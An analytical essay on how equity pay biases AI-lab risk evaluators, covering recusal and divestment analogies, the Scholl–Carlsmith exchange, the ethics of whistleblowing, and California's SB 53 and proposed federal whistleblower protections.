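The auditors' rule covers the people who check the accounts, those who supervise them, and partners who work in the same office as the lead partner. If one of them owns stock in the client, the whole firm normally loses its independence, so colleagues have a reason to check on each other. The Food and Drug Administration similarly bars many of its staff from owning shares in the drug companies it regulates.

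The tax relief removes one reason to keep a holding. A judge or official who has to sell can apply for a certificate and move the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. This postpones her capital gains tax until she sells those investments.

Even clear rules need someone to enforce them. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock. Judges have to notice their own conflicts, and many of the judges the newspaper contacted blamed oversights. To enforce a rule at an AI lab, someone other than the evaluator would need to keep a list of her holdings and compare it with her assignments.

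### Recusal and divestment at a lab

The auditors' rule would transfer most easily to outside organizations that test models. Such an organization could bar its staff and their spouses from owning any stock in a lab the staff evaluate. The main drawback is that former lab employees, who are often the best qualified testers, may hold shares they cannot yet sell.

A recusal rule like the one for judges would disqualify almost everyone in a lab who understands the model. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay. The justices ruled on the case despite their financial interest in the answer, because every other federal judge had one too and disqualifying them all would have left nobody to decide. A lab has a weaker excuse for letting people with a financial interest decide, because it created that shared interest when it chose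 how to pay its staff.

Voluntary recusal might make decisions worse. Suppose five people decide on a release, and the two who worry most about being biased step aside. The other three may be just as biased and less aware of it. A lab could instead have evaluators who hold stock run the tests and explain the results, then let a panel with no equity decide whether the model is ready. This would keep equity out of the final decision, although the panel would still depend on tests that stockholders had designed.

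An evaluator removes the conflict more thoroughly by selling her shares, but tender offers and lock-ups limit sales of vested equity, and she normally cannot sell unvested equity at all. If she sold $10 million in shares, of which $8 million was capital gain, she would owe about $1.9 million in tax at the top federal rate of 23.8 percent. She would probably have to pay most of this eventually, so the real cost of selling is paying it early and giving up any further rise in the share price. Congress could offer evaluators the same tax relief as judges, but this would do little for restricted stock units, whose value is taxed as ordinary pay when they turn into shares.

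Instead of selling her shares, an evaluator could hedge them by buying put options, which would give her the right to sell the shares later at a fixed price. She would then not lose much if the price fell. But if her options covered more shares than she owned, she would gain from bad news about the company and have a conflict in the opposite direction.

Sometimes divestment would change very little. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky explained why Amodei was not planning to sell or donate all her Anthropic shares. It was her decision, the shares carried important voting rights, and he could not claim to be impartial about a company run by his wife whether or not she owned part of it. The last point is sound in his case, but it applies much less to an ordinary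 evaluator, whose main tie to the company besides her job may be her stock.

### Adam Scholl's proposal and Joe Carlsmith's reply

Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, argued that nearly everyone responsible for sounding the alarm at AI companies risked losing huge sums by doing so, and that the companies could avoid this "simply by compensating risk evaluators in cash instead". He suspected that making advanced AI safe would be hard, but thought that even if it were easy, survival might depend on getting basic precautions like this one right.

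A year later Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character and guiding principles of its Claude models. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing the equity lose its value, but recognized that some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

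Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. Equity could bias his view of the facts, and it could also lead him to favor shareholders' interests over the world's. He said that refusing it would largely remove both dangers, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also valued the security, the freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects, and the chance to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that not all of these reasons were altruistic.

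Carlsmith planned to accept the equity for now and keep thinking. He would consider selling it or giving it up if his role changed or if he came to see the downsides differently. He was also unsure, in some cases, which general rule was best to promote. A lab could stop giving equity to anyone, or it could pay only its safety staff in cash and keep their total pay similar. If labs did neither, people could still expect safety staff to turn down equity voluntarily and get nothing in its place. He treated these as separate questions and left them open.

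Carlsmith's financial cushion mainly makes it easier for him to act on a concern by leaving, but a person who can afford to lose $10 million may still hope not to. His plan to reconsider is weak in a different way, because he will have a stake in the answer when he does. Anthropic's share price more than tripled between April and November 2026, so anyone who put off the decision had much more to give up by the end of the year. He could reduce this problem by writing down now what would make him sell and asking a friend with no Anthropic stock to tell him when it has happened.

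### Objections to paying evaluators in cash

Several people objected to Scholl's proposal on practical grounds. One commenter on his post estimated that mid-level researchers at large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. By that estimate, replacing the equity of a thousand employees with cash would cost roughly $600 million a year. Another commenter pointed out that only a small fraction of those employees evaluate risks. Doing this for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which is very little for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

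Offering cash equal to the stock's value on the day of the offer would not keep pay equal. Someone who took cash instead of $1 million in Anthropic stock in 2024 would have missed out on about $65 million. Few people expected such a large rise, but candidates for safety jobs now know that it can happen. Some may choose to work on model capabilities instead, because they can still get stock in those jobs. The problem is much worse if an evaluator has to refuse equity and gets nothing in its place. On the commenter's figures, her pay would fall by two-thirds, from perhaps $850,000 to about $280,000. A lab that wants good evaluators should therefore make up the difference in cash, and might have to offer more than the equity was worth on the day of the grant.

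Paying evaluators in cash also does nothing about stock they already own. A capable evaluator may have spent three years building models at the same lab and may hold a lot of its stock. The lab would have to let her sell before she took the post, or accept that her conflict of interest would fade slowly. One commenter also expected such a pay rule to make people more reluctant to move into or out of evaluation, although he thought labs should define these roles clearly anyway.

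Carlsmith noted that a cash salary can bias people too, since an employee may not want to put it at risk by annoying colleagues. But much less money is at stake than with equity. Suppose an evaluator earns $850,000 a year in cash and calls for a delay that lowers the share price by 5 percent. If there is a 2 percent chance that she loses her job over it and needs a year to find another, her expected loss is $17,000. A colleague with $10 million in stock faces the same risk to her job and also loses $500,000 on her shares. Cash pay removes most of the financial incentive to avoid delays. It gives less protection when the question is whether the company should exist, because a shutdown would end everyone's salary.

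The most interesting objection is that equity makes a warning more persuasive. Giving up equity can be good evidence of sincerity, and an evaluator with stock can tell her colleagues that a delay will hurt her as much as it hurts them. The commenter who raised this also thought other staff would be more loyal to evaluators they saw as normal employees. Another commenter replied that a company should act on a sound risk estimate regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or what she gave up to speak. The first agreed in principle but did not expect labs to work that well in practice.

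Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much equity improves persuasion compared with how much it harms judgment. Suppose an evaluator without stock recognizes 80 percent of dangerous models and convinces the executives to stop half of those releases. She then stops 40 percent of dangerous releases. If stock lowers her recognition rate to 60 percent but raises her success with the executives to 70 percent, she stops 42 percent, which is slightly better. If it raises her success only to 60 percent, she stops 36 percent, and paying her in cash is better. Nobody has measured either effect at a lab.

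Two other considerations favor cash. First, equity can bias every judgment an evaluator makes, but it makes her more credible only when she warns of danger. Second, outsiders find it hard to tell which warnings could lose the speaker money. Many people already assume that labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, so a warning from someone with no stock may be more convincing in public. The commenter who set out the case for equity still concluded that labs should pay evaluators in cash.

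One person in the same discussion proposed "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide when it had happened, and an evaluator could still persuade herself that her lab was on course for it. Another person asked why labs shouldn't replace evaluators' pay with a huge prize for proving a risk. That would exclude anyone who needs a salary, and it would reward evaluators for raising alarms rather than for being accurate. It would also leave an evaluator unpaid if her warning prevented the accident that would have proved the risk.

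### Pledging shares to charity

If all evaluators refused equity, charities would lose the money that some evaluators intended to give away. Carlsmith thought that many people who share his moral outlook should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some who work on safety, had accepted equity despite the conflict of interest, though he said this depended on how much they ended up donating, and to whom. The argument is strongest for staff whose judgments have little influence on safety. An evaluator with a large influence on releases could do more harm through one biased decision than her donations could make up for.

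Some staff hope that pledging their equity to charity will remove the conflict of interest by taking away the personal gain. Another Anthropic employee who replied to Scholl had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their equity and expected to donate most of the rest, but wrote that donations that depended on Anthropic's success were "still a source of bias". They argued that their own shares added very little to this bias, because colleagues with similar values had pledged far more. By this reasoning, the employee would have almost the same charitable interest in Anthropic's success without owning any stock.

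The sums that Anthropic's staff have pledged support this point. TechCrunch's estimates of the pledges and the company's match add up to about $76 billion, so the charities would lose about $3.8 billion if the share price fell by 5 percent. Suppose an evaluator cares about causes that will receive just a tenth of the money. Those causes would lose $380 million, while she would lose $500,000 on her own $10 million holding. If she is a committed altruist, refusing equity would remove only the smaller of these two interests. But a committed altruist also has a strong reason to care about the people whom a dangerous release could harm.

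The employee's argument therefore shows that refusing equity has limits, but it also counts against pledges as a remedy, because the value of a pledge still depends on the share price. To end that dependence, the evaluator would have to transfer her shares irrevocably to a charity or a donor-advised fund (an account that holds money for later gifts), which would have to sell them quickly and invest the proceeds elsewhere. She would still have an interest in her colleagues' pledges.

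The employee also said that they had advocated inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, and could not recall ever thinking about their equity while doing so. Another participant replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, but remained confident that friends and colleagues distorted their views much more than equity did. They guessed that the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily mattered ten times as much. The guess may be right, since equity is only one of several explanations for what lab staff believe. But a lab can change how it pays its staff much more easily than it can change who their friends are.

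### What labs require now

No frontier lab appears to have announced that it pays its risk evaluators only in cash. When Scholl made his proposal, job advertisements for safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered equity. Carlsmith's exchange with him a year later shows that Anthropic was still giving equity to new hires whose work affects safety.

No lab appears to encourage evaluators to hedge their equity. Many large listed companies forbid employees to hedge company stock, because they want staff to share the shareholders' losses. Lock-up agreements usually prohibit hedging as well as sales, so most of Anthropic's staff probably cannot hedge yet. A company ban on hedging makes sense for a sales manager, but it preserves the financial interest that makes an evaluator's judgment less reliable, so a lab could reasonably exempt evaluators.

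Auditor independence rules cover accountants who examine a company's finances, not organizations that test AI models. No comparable US rule seems to stop a model tester from owning stock in the lab that made the model. Whether testers may own such stock depends on their own policies and their contracts with labs.

Labs have done more to keep overseers free of equity. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, hold none. OpenAI announced a stronger rule in 2019, when it created its commercial arm. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in that arm at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. This was a recusal rule much like the one for judges, but it didn't apply to the staff who tested models.

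Overseers who own no stock may judge a danger more impartially than anyone else at a lab, but they can do little about it if the people who do own stock refuse to go along. The independent directors who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 held no equity in OpenAI, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can likewise overrule its trustees.

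## How much income a researcher must risk to speak or leave

Suppose a researcher helped train a new model. Her lab has publicly promised to check, before releasing any model, whether it helps people make biological weapons. Two weeks before the release, she finds no results for that check in the test records, and a colleague tells her that managers dropped it to save time. She has $2 million in unvested equity and $300,000 in savings. If she goes to a newspaper, the lab will probably fire her and she will lose the $2 million.

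Whether a researcher may keep quiet depends partly on why anyone would have a duty to expose an employer. Some philosophers base the duty on the harm a warning could prevent, and others on the employee's own part in the wrong.

### Harm and complicity

The business ethicist Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for going public about an unsafe product while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end crash. *DeGeorge's Conditions* (Lee, 2006) quotes them. Employees may go public if the harm would be serious and considerable, if they have told their superiors, and if they have then tried every channel inside the company, including the board. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened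 serious harm".

Under De George's conditions, the researcher is not yet even permitted to go public, because she has told nobody about her concern. If her manager and the board both dismiss it, she probably will be, since a model that helps people make biological weapons could do enormous harm. But two weeks is a short time to reach a board, and the conditions suit a car that stays on sale for years better than a model release that may be hard to undo.

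A duty is harder to establish. A gap in the test records is some evidence, but the lab may have stored the results elsewhere, and copying the records may break her confidentiality agreement. The last condition is easier to meet here than in many cases, because the lab could fix the problem by running the test, and an embarrassing article might persuade it to. But if she thinks an article has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, De George's conditions give her no duty. That is hard to accept when the danger is great. If the missing test has a 1 percent chance of leading to 100,000 deaths, a one-in-five chance of preventing this would save 200 lives on average.

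None of the five conditions mentions what she would lose by speaking, but the usual theory behind them does. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* describes that theory as requiring people to prevent serious harm to others if they can do so without losing much themselves.

Michael Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this theory does not fit the facts. He tests it against the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly testified to a presidential commission after the shuttle exploded and killed its crew. He could no longer prevent that harm, and testifying damaged his career, yet many people think he did what he should have done. Davis also points out that some whistleblowers expose wrongs, such as deception, that may cause no obvious harm. Defenders of the theory reply that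 he misread both the theory and the cases.

On Davis's account, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work for a legitimate organization that she joined voluntarily, and if she believes that the organization is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be justified and true. The duty comes from her part in the wrong, so she does not need to show that speaking will succeed.

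The researcher trained the model, so her work contributes to whatever is wrong with releasing it. Breaking a public promise about biological weapons is probably a serious wrong even if the model is harmless, because people rely on the promise. If her belief is justified and true, she has a duty under Davis's account that she may not have under De George's. The two accounts also have different implications for several of her colleagues.

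| Who knows about the missing test | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher who trained the model and has the records | A duty if publicity would very probably get the test run | A duty |
| An engineer on an unrelated product who has the same records | The same duty as the researcher | Probably none, because her work does not contribute |
| A researcher who trained the model and has heard only a rumor | No duty | No duty until she has good reason to believe it |
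| A researcher who learns after the release that a late test found no danger | No duty, because there is no harm to prevent | Possibly a duty, if the lab is still misleading the public |

The engineer's case counts against Davis. It seems wrong that someone who could prevent a disaster may ignore it because she works on another floor. The rumor and the late test count in his favor, or at least don't count against him. Someone could reasonably accept both grounds for the duty and think the researcher's duty is stronger because both apply to her.

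On De George's view, a researcher who resigns quietly achieves nothing unless her leaving somehow prevents the harm. On Davis's view, resigning ends her future contribution, but the model she has already trained will still go on sale, so she may have to speak as well. A researcher who thinks the whole project is wrong, as Jacob Coxon did, has a better reason to leave than one who objects to a single missing test.

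Some staff may have a duty to report wrongdoing as an ordinary part of their job. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power?* describes a theory by Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola in which reporting is one of the ways an organization corrects itself, and people such as internal investigators have this duty because of their role. A risk evaluator who notices a missing test should report it internally for the same reason that an accountant should report missing money. Jing objects that the theory relies on organizations that are already open and working well, which is a serious limitation if managers dropped the test on purpose.

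### Whether a large loss excuses silence

Many people would admire the researcher for speaking but would not blame her for keeping quiet. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. People have to make only modest sacrifices to protect strangers.
2. Losing $2 million is not a modest sacrifice.
3. Reporting the missing test is a way of protecting strangers.

US law is mostly consistent with the first premise and often goes further. According to Frazier's *The Case for a Duty to Report*, California and nearly all other states impose no general duty to rescue. Even supporters of such a duty tend to argue that it would require little sacrifice from the rescuer.

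A fixed limit on sacrifice is hard to defend, however, because it would excuse the researcher equally whether her silence endangered one stranger or a million. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed in 1982 that people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, but only up to some multiple. If the multiple is 100, the researcher may stay silent to keep her $2 million unless the expected benefit to others of speaking exceeds about $200 million.

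Suppose the missing test has a 1-in-50 chance of preventing a disaster, and speaking makes the lab 30 percentage points more likely to run it. If the disaster would cost $50 billion, the expected benefit of speaking is $300 million, and she has to speak. She does not have to if the disaster would cost $5 billion, because the expected benefit is then $30 million.

A researcher's wealth also matters. If the value of money follows the logarithmic rule, losing $2 million hurts a colleague with $20 million in other savings about one-twentieth as much as it hurts the researcher. The colleague's threshold is then about $9 million instead of $200 million, so the colleague has to speak in both cases. The multiple of 100 is invented, and a multiple of 1,000 would excuse the researcher from speaking in both cases. But with any fixed multiple, the excuse weakens as the harm or the person's wealth grows.

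Rejecting multiples in favor of the respectable view that no one ever has to ruin herself for strangers would not obviously excuse the researcher. She would still have $300,000 and skills that employers want, which is more than most people ever have.

Her loss is also smaller than the second premise implies. Unvested equity pays for work she has not yet done, and after leaving she can work for someone else. If a new employer would give her $1.5 million in stock for the same period, she loses $500,000 by moving, not $2 million. But she could lose more than the equity if other labs refused to hire her.

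The third premise is the weakest for anyone who accepts Davis's account. If the researcher's own work makes the release possible, she is more like a driver who learns that his cargo is poisonous and keeps driving because he needs the fee than a passer-by who could rescue someone. People usually accept a large loss as an excuse for not helping, but much less readily as an excuse for taking part in harm. However, her contribution is small and the lab could release the model without her, so the comparison with the driver only partly fits.

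Even if all three premises were true, they would excuse her only for not calling a reporter, the step she fears would lose her $2 million. She would still have no excuse for failing to ask her manager where the results are, because she risks very little by asking.

### Whether choosing the pay weakens the excuse

On a harsher view, a researcher who chose to be paid in stock also chose the pressure that comes with it. Criminal law has a similar rule. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for US state laws, excuses some crimes that a person commits under threat, but not if he recklessly put himself where such threats were likely. For example, someone who joins a violent gang cannot easily claim that the gang forced him to rob a shop.

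This argument holds only if the researcher chose freely and could have foreseen the pressure. It works fairly well for a senior researcher who negotiates a $20 million grant in late 2026. She can read about OpenAI's exit agreements and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign one, and she probably has other offers. She could ask for more cash, or save enough to be able to leave.

By contrast, nobody could have expected a junior employee hired in 2024 to plan for her equity becoming most of what she owned. It looked like a modest bonus when she accepted it, but the New York Times estimated that someone given options on $30,000 of Anthropic stock that year would on average hold about $2 million of stock once it had vested. Likewise, OpenAI staff who overlooked the clause threatening their vested units accepted equity without knowingly accepting that threat.

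Her excuse weakens once she sees what her stock is worth, because she can then sell some when the rules allow and avoid spending money she has not received. If she instead takes out a mortgage she can pay only with stock that vests next year, she has chosen part of the pressure herself.

A researcher may foresee the financial risk of being paid in stock and still have little choice about accepting it. Few employers offer work on making frontier models safer, and all of them seem to pay in stock. If accepting that pay removed her excuse for not speaking or leaving, careful people would have one more reason to avoid labs. The loss is also just as large when she has foreseen it. The argument that she foresaw the loss weakens the excuse of a well-informed senior employee, but it does not show that she must give up everything.

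### Responsibility for a biased belief

So far the researcher has known that something was wrong. She might instead persuade herself that the missing test does not matter, because earlier models passed it and the new one is only slightly more capable. Her belief would be sincere, but she would not hold it without the $2 million at stake.

On one view, a researcher is answerable for a belief if she neglected ways to check it. This holds only if she had a way to check, was at fault for not using it, and was likely to have been corrected by it. It must also be true that people are answerable for what they do out of ignorance that is their own fault.

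Holly Smith examined the last step in a 1983 article, *Culpable Ignorance*. In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the baby's eyes. He would have known the danger if he had read his latest medical journal. Smith called his failure to read it a "benighting act" because it left him in the dark when he treated the baby.

We can easily blame the doctor for not reading the journal, but Smith saw that it is harder to explain why he is also to blame for the injury, since he turned on the oxygen to help the baby. Another doctor might have ignored the same journal but had no premature babies to treat that week. If blame depends on a person's state of mind, the two doctors seem equally to blame. Likewise, two researchers might dismiss missing tests with the same carelessness, and only one of their models might turn out to be dangerous.

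Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen raised a different problem, whether the neglect was the person's fault. If the researcher did not realize that she ought to check her reasoning, she failed to check out of ignorance. To blame her for that failure, we would need to find something she neglected earlier, and the same problem would come up there. They argued that she is to blame only if this search ends at a moment when she knowingly did wrong. Rosen thought that we can rarely be confident such a moment occurred, and so can rarely be confident in blaming anyone.

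The philosopher William FitzPatrick replied that the search can also end with a fault such as arrogance, laziness or a habit of dismissing unwelcome evidence, if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid it. This seems closer to how people judge professionals. Few patients would forgive a surgeon who never thought to count his instruments and left one inside them.

A researcher at a frontier lab may be blameworthy even by Rosen's standard. Many have read that incentives distort judgment, and some have probably thought of asking a friend without stock to check their reasoning and then put it off, which would be knowing neglect. The case is harder when a researcher is so sure of her integrity that she never thinks to ask, perhaps because of the bias itself. FitzPatrick could blame her for overconfidence, but Rosen would hesitate to blame her.

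The least certain step is whether a check would have corrected her. Even when advisers saw the evidence before learning about their commission, most of those with a conflict still recommended the product that paid them. So a researcher who skips such a check has been careless, but the check might well have left her belief unchanged. It is fair to expect her to explain why she did not look and to look now, but much less fair to treat her as if she had knowingly approved a dangerous release.

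### The argument for staying

A worried researcher may decide that she can do more good by keeping her job. She can argue against bad decisions, see results that outsiders never see, and keep someone less careful from taking her place. All three claims can be true, but they are much stronger for some researchers than for others.

Staff sometimes influence a lab, as William Saunders and his colleagues did when OpenAI drafted its Preparedness Framework, but they can also lose that influence abruptly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot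 tell who is right, but colleagues who are thinking of objecting may conclude that they could lose their jobs too.

A researcher who reads alarming test results but never raises them is no more useful than someone who has not seen them. If she cannot imagine any result that would make her go to a regulator, her access to such results is not much of a reason to stay.

A researcher who stays at a lab because her replacement might be less careful can easily overstate the difference she makes. If she notices 80 percent of skipped tests and her replacement would notice 70 percent, by staying she catches one more in every ten. The difference could be much larger if the lab would leave her post empty or give it to someone who never objects. It could also grow if all the careful staff left together.

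Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and push the research harder. Williams criticized theories that consider only consequences for implying that George should obviously accept. He thought the answer was not obvious, because George has a special responsibility for what he himself does. Davis's account supports Williams, since a person who contributes to a wrong still contributes to it even if someone else would have done more harm.

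Someone who thinks mainly about consequences can reply that George's wish to avoid taking part is a poor reason to let more weapons be made. That argument is strong at a lab, where a careful employee might prevent deaths. But an employee with $2 million still to vest would also benefit financially from accepting it, so she has reason to distrust it.

A researcher who stays in her job for the influence it gives her has no reason, on that account, to keep stock she is free to sell, because her influence comes from the job rather than the shares. She may have other good reasons to keep it, such as her family's security, but those are separate from the case for staying. She can also ask whether she would stay if her remaining equity had already vested, because if she would leave, influence is probably not what keeps her there now.

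If a researcher has stayed at a lab for two years to have influence, she should be able to name decisions that went differently because of her. Those decisions are better evidence than her hopes of future influence. An honest case for staying must also allow that some events would defeat it. If she says she must stay because managers listen to her, and later says she must stay because they have stopped listening and need her more than ever, then nothing that happens could change her conclusion. She could avoid this by naming in advance an event that would make her leave, for example that the lab skips a promised test and the board does nothing about it.

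Passing these tests would not prove that her motives are pure. A researcher can have mixed motives and still have a sound argument, just as a surgeon can operate for the fee and be right that the patient needs the operation. The tests mainly expose cases in which the argument has no influence on her conclusion.

### What the law changes

In June 2025 a working group set up by California's governor pointed out that a company could legally release a model without following its own safety protocol. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), treated this as a reason to consider broader protection for whistleblowers. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, so an employee could lose her job for reporting a danger that no law yet prohibited.

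SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, partly closed that gap. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the researcher's lab promised the biological weapons test in its framework, skipping the test could now be illegal. The law also forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

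The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes risk evaluators, but may not include researchers who train models. The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not calls to newspapers, which De George and Davis were writing about.

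The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people, including former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

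Congress could also weaken California's SB 53. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, according to the office of one of its sponsors (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for employees survives.

Securities rules bar companies from silencing whistleblowers, and critics accused OpenAI of breaking those rules in 2024. The rules matter more at Anthropic now that it is publicly listed. If a listed lab tells investors that it tests every model and then skips a test, an employee may be able to report a securities violation as well as a safety concern.

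| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending in November 2026 | In force |
| Remedies after retaliation | Court orders and lawyers' fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement, back pay (double in some cases) and costs |
| Reward for a successful report | None | None | 10 to 30 percent of large penalties |
| Does it restore lost equity? | Not expressly | Possibly, through reinstatement or damages | Possibly, through reinstatement or damages |

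None of these laws guarantees a dismissed researcher her equity. If a court reinstates her, her grant may start vesting again, and courts have sometimes compensated whistleblowers for lost stock options. But she first has to show that the lab fired her for speaking. SB 53 makes this easier, because once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

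Under the law, a researcher who resigns in protest is financially worse off than one who stays and reports. She forfeits her unvested equity under the ordinary terms of her grant, and this loss does not count as retaliation unless the lab made her job so unbearable that she had to leave.

### Who speaks up, and whether rewards matter

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what whistleblowers wanted and what happened to them. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using interviews and news reports. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries.

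At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers, or 87 percent, seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive for eight, or 27 percent, and at least ten had a grudge. Beri and Baker found only one who may have acted for money alone, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent suffered career harm, with the ranges allowing for unclear records. Whistleblowing helped the careers of at least 17 percent.

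These figures cannot show what makes people speak, because everyone in the sample spoke. Colleagues who kept quiet may have had equally strong moral feelings. The sample also favors famous cases, and famous whistleblowers have good reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of drug industry whistleblowers, who likewise named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives.

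Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the low figure for money does not show that rewards fail, either. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, offers a better comparison. It examines who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the companies' auditors did.

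In health care, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care companies get much of their revenue from government, and the False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government keep a share of what it recovers, usually 15 to 25 percent. Dyck and colleagues concluded that money helps explain why employees come forward. Other differences between the industries may also contribute to the gap. Health care staff may feel a stronger professional duty, and lawsuits under the Act leave a public record that makes an employee's role easier to find. Still, the gap is large, and experiments that Beri and Baker cite also found that rewards increase reporting.

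The two studies are compatible, because a person may want to speak for moral reasons but be unable to afford it. A reward then makes speaking affordable, though it isn't the motive. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82 percent of cases where the employee's name was known, the employee was fired, quit under pressure or had their job changed substantially. Without a reward, most of these employees had little to gain financially from speaking.

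Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 percent that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, because whistleblowers at top labs give up such lucrative careers. At the commission's rates, the researcher would need a penalty of $6.7 million to $20 million to replace her $2 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small, even if California paid rewards. She might also receive nothing. The commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid 47 people, though many of the tips were poor and most awards concern tips from earlier years.

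Rewards could create a new bias toward seeing violations that are not there. Beri and Baker answer that false tips do little damage if the office receiving them can sort them well. They would also consider smaller rewards, or none, for people such as auditors who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing. A risk evaluator might belong in that group if her lab paid her in cash and rewarded her for finding problems. At present her stock gives her the opposite incentive, which a reward would partly offset.
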